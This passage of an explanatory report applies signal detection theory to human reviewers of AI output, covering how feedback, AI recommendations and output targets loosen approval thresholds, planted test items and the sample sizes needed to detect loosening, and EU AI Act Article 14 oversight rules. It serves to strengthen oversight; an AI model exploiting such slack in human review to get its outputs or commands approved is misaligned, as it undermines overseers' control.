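Feedback on real cases carries a similar risk. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted the decision threshold, c, by about one standard deviation more when people got feedback after every answer than when they got none. Feedback after each block of answers had no clear effect, but that evidence all came from one publication. If faults are rare, frequent reports that nothing was wrong could teach a code reviewer to stop looking. Feedback on planted faults avoids this problem.

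Planted items also take up reviewers' time, and the software has to block a planted code change or target if someone approves it. A second reviewer might be a better use of that time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each image.

### Holding back the machine's verdict

To test whether a recommendation lowers people's thresholds, Benk and Miller asked participants to find themes in sets of 16 words. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. These came alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group could explore the evidence with AI help but never saw a recommendation.

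| Condition | Change in c compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

All three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold. The drop of 0.34 is nearly as large as the 0.4 difference between the careful and the loosened reviewer in our examples. People who received a recommendation alone or with an explanation also became more lenient between the training and test phases. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling right themes from wrong ones, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

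Overall accuracy didn't differ between the groups. People without AI help were quite strict, with an average c of 1.16, so a lower threshold wasn't necessarily worse. It meant more false positives and fewer misses, which would matter if a false positive were an innocent suspect. People without a recommendation also took longer, spending 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

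This experiment supports withholding the recommendation altogether, but didn't test showing it after the reviewer has decided. The EDPS says delaying the recommendation can reduce automation bias and notes that some radiologists already record a first judgement before they see the AI system's. It recommends that auditors check whether this order works better in a given setting. It suggests asking for a prior decision only where time isn't critical, so the method may be hardest to use where volume pressure is greatest.

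An organisation that stores reviewers' answers from before and after they see advice can also count how often the advice turns a correct answer into a wrong one and how often it corrects a wrong one. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared US military cadets with the general public, gave both answers. They identified an aircraft, saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and then confirmed or changed their answer. But reviewers who know they will see the AI system's advice may put little effort into the first answer.

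### Adding or changing reviewers

Two reviewers can compensate for each other's loose thresholds. Suppose two people with the loosened reviewer's rates judge each candidate separately, and the organisation accepts only those both approve. If their errors are independent, together they accept 0.74 × 0.74 = 55% of good candidates and 0.195 × 0.195 = 3.8% of bad ones. In the poor pool, 38% of their acceptances are false, compared with 61% for one careful reviewer. However, two reviewers need twice the labour and miss 45 of the 100 good candidates, compared with 40 for the careful reviewer.

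In practice, two reviewers' errors will overlap, especially if both see the same machine suggestion. The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision and two reviewers who decide without seeing each other's decisions. Deciding separately keeps one reviewer's verdict from influencing the other's.

Evidence on searching in pairs is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed fewer cancers, but having two searchers work together was among the methods that failed in Wolfe's experiments.

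Yu and colleagues suggest rotating the people who review AI-written code, so that no one handles too much of it. They also suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside later defects. They didn't test either idea. Rotation could help if repetition makes reviewers careless, but it also takes them off code they know well, which could reduce their ability to tell good code from bad (d').

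Their third proposal is to check long runs of approvals by the same person, which makes sense where approvals are uncommon. At the 36.8% approval rate in the second half of their reviews, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance about once in 22,000 tries. But someone who rightly approves 97% of an agent's commands has a 54% chance of approving any given 20 in a row.

Random audits don't have this problem, because the auditor examines the candidates directly. High agreement with a machine doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. To tell whether that was too often, the auditors would need to know how often the recommendations were right.

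Who does the auditing also matters. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who check individual outputs, people who look for patterns over days or weeks, and people who enforce regulations. Someone checking individual outputs is unlikely to notice a threshold falling gradually. The auditor needs to be independent of senior managers, who may have lowered the standard themselves.

### How many test items would reveal loosening?

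An organisation can measure a reviewer's threshold by planting good and bad items among the real cases and calculating d' and c each month. Both kinds are necessary because accepting more of the planted bad items could reflect either a looser threshold or a loss of skill, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

The estimates will vary by chance even if the reviewer doesn't change. If the organisation plants n good and n bad items, the standard error of c (a measure of this chance variation) is approximately

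SE(c) = ½ × √{[H(1 − H)/φ(z(H))² + F(1 − F)/φ(z(F))²] / n}

H is the detection rate, F is the false-positive rate, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The result is about 1.05/√n for the careful reviewer and about 0.99/√n for the loosened reviewer.

Suppose the reviewer's c falls from 0.5 to 0.1 between one month and the next while d' stays at 1.5. The table shows the chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. The middle column gives the 95% margin of error for the first month.

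| Planted items per month | Margin of error for c | Chance of detecting the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 good, 10 bad | ±0.65 | 14% |
| 25 good, 25 bad | ±0.41 | 28% |
| 50 good, 50 bad | ±0.29 | 50% |
| 100 good, 100 bad | ±0.21 | 79% |
| 200 good, 200 bad | ±0.15 | 98% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift in a reviewer's threshold, the organisation needs a little over 200 items a month, or about 105 if it already knows the reviewer's usual threshold from a long record. A loss of skill is harder to detect, because the standard error of d' (skill) is twice that of c (the threshold). Detecting a drop in d' from 1.5 to 1.0 would take about 500 items a month.

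Whether this is practical depends on how long each case takes. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds per case can judge 200 planted items in just over an hour, but at half an hour per case, the same items would take 100 hours. A software company could give ten reviewers 20 items each and calculate one result for the team. That could reveal a general decline but would hide a single careless reviewer. Combining reviewers with different cut-offs would also make the team's d' look lower than its members' own.

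Small samples can also produce a false-positive rate of zero, and z(0) is infinite. With ten bad items a month, the careful reviewer would accept none of them in about a third of months. Caruso and colleagues handled such cases by counting half an acceptance instead of none.

An organisation can also use planted items to separate loosening from the effect of AI tools that make every candidate look more polished. If it keeps the items' quality and appearance the same, it can tell whether the reviewer's cut-off has moved. But it also needs newer items that look like current candidates, or it will miss the rise in wrong acceptances that the extra polish causes.

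The test can shift the reviewer's threshold. If an organisation adds 100 good and 100 bad items to the poor pool, the share of good candidates rises from 10% to about 17%, which could make the reviewer more lenient. Spreading the items over several months could reduce this effect, but the organisation would then take longer to notice a change.

### What EU rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. Providers must supply them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them.

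The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to trust a system's output too much or without thinking. Awareness is a modest requirement, since someone can know about automation bias and still apply a lower threshold to whatever the machine recommends.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, if the system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The check may therefore be missing in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

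These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

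The EDPS guidance is more practical but doesn't interpret the law. It recommends enough time for each review, training that includes examples of the system's mistakes, protection for operators who overrule the system, and regular external audits. It also describes threat image projection as a way to keep operators alert.

Article 14 doesn't mention output targets. The EDPS partly blames performance targets for staff processing Robodebt notices without proper review, and warns that time, cost and profit pressures can undermine oversight. But it doesn't recommend limiting the number of approvals a manager may demand. An organisation could warn its reviewers about automation bias, let them override the machine, and still expect 250 acceptances from a pool with 100 good candidates.
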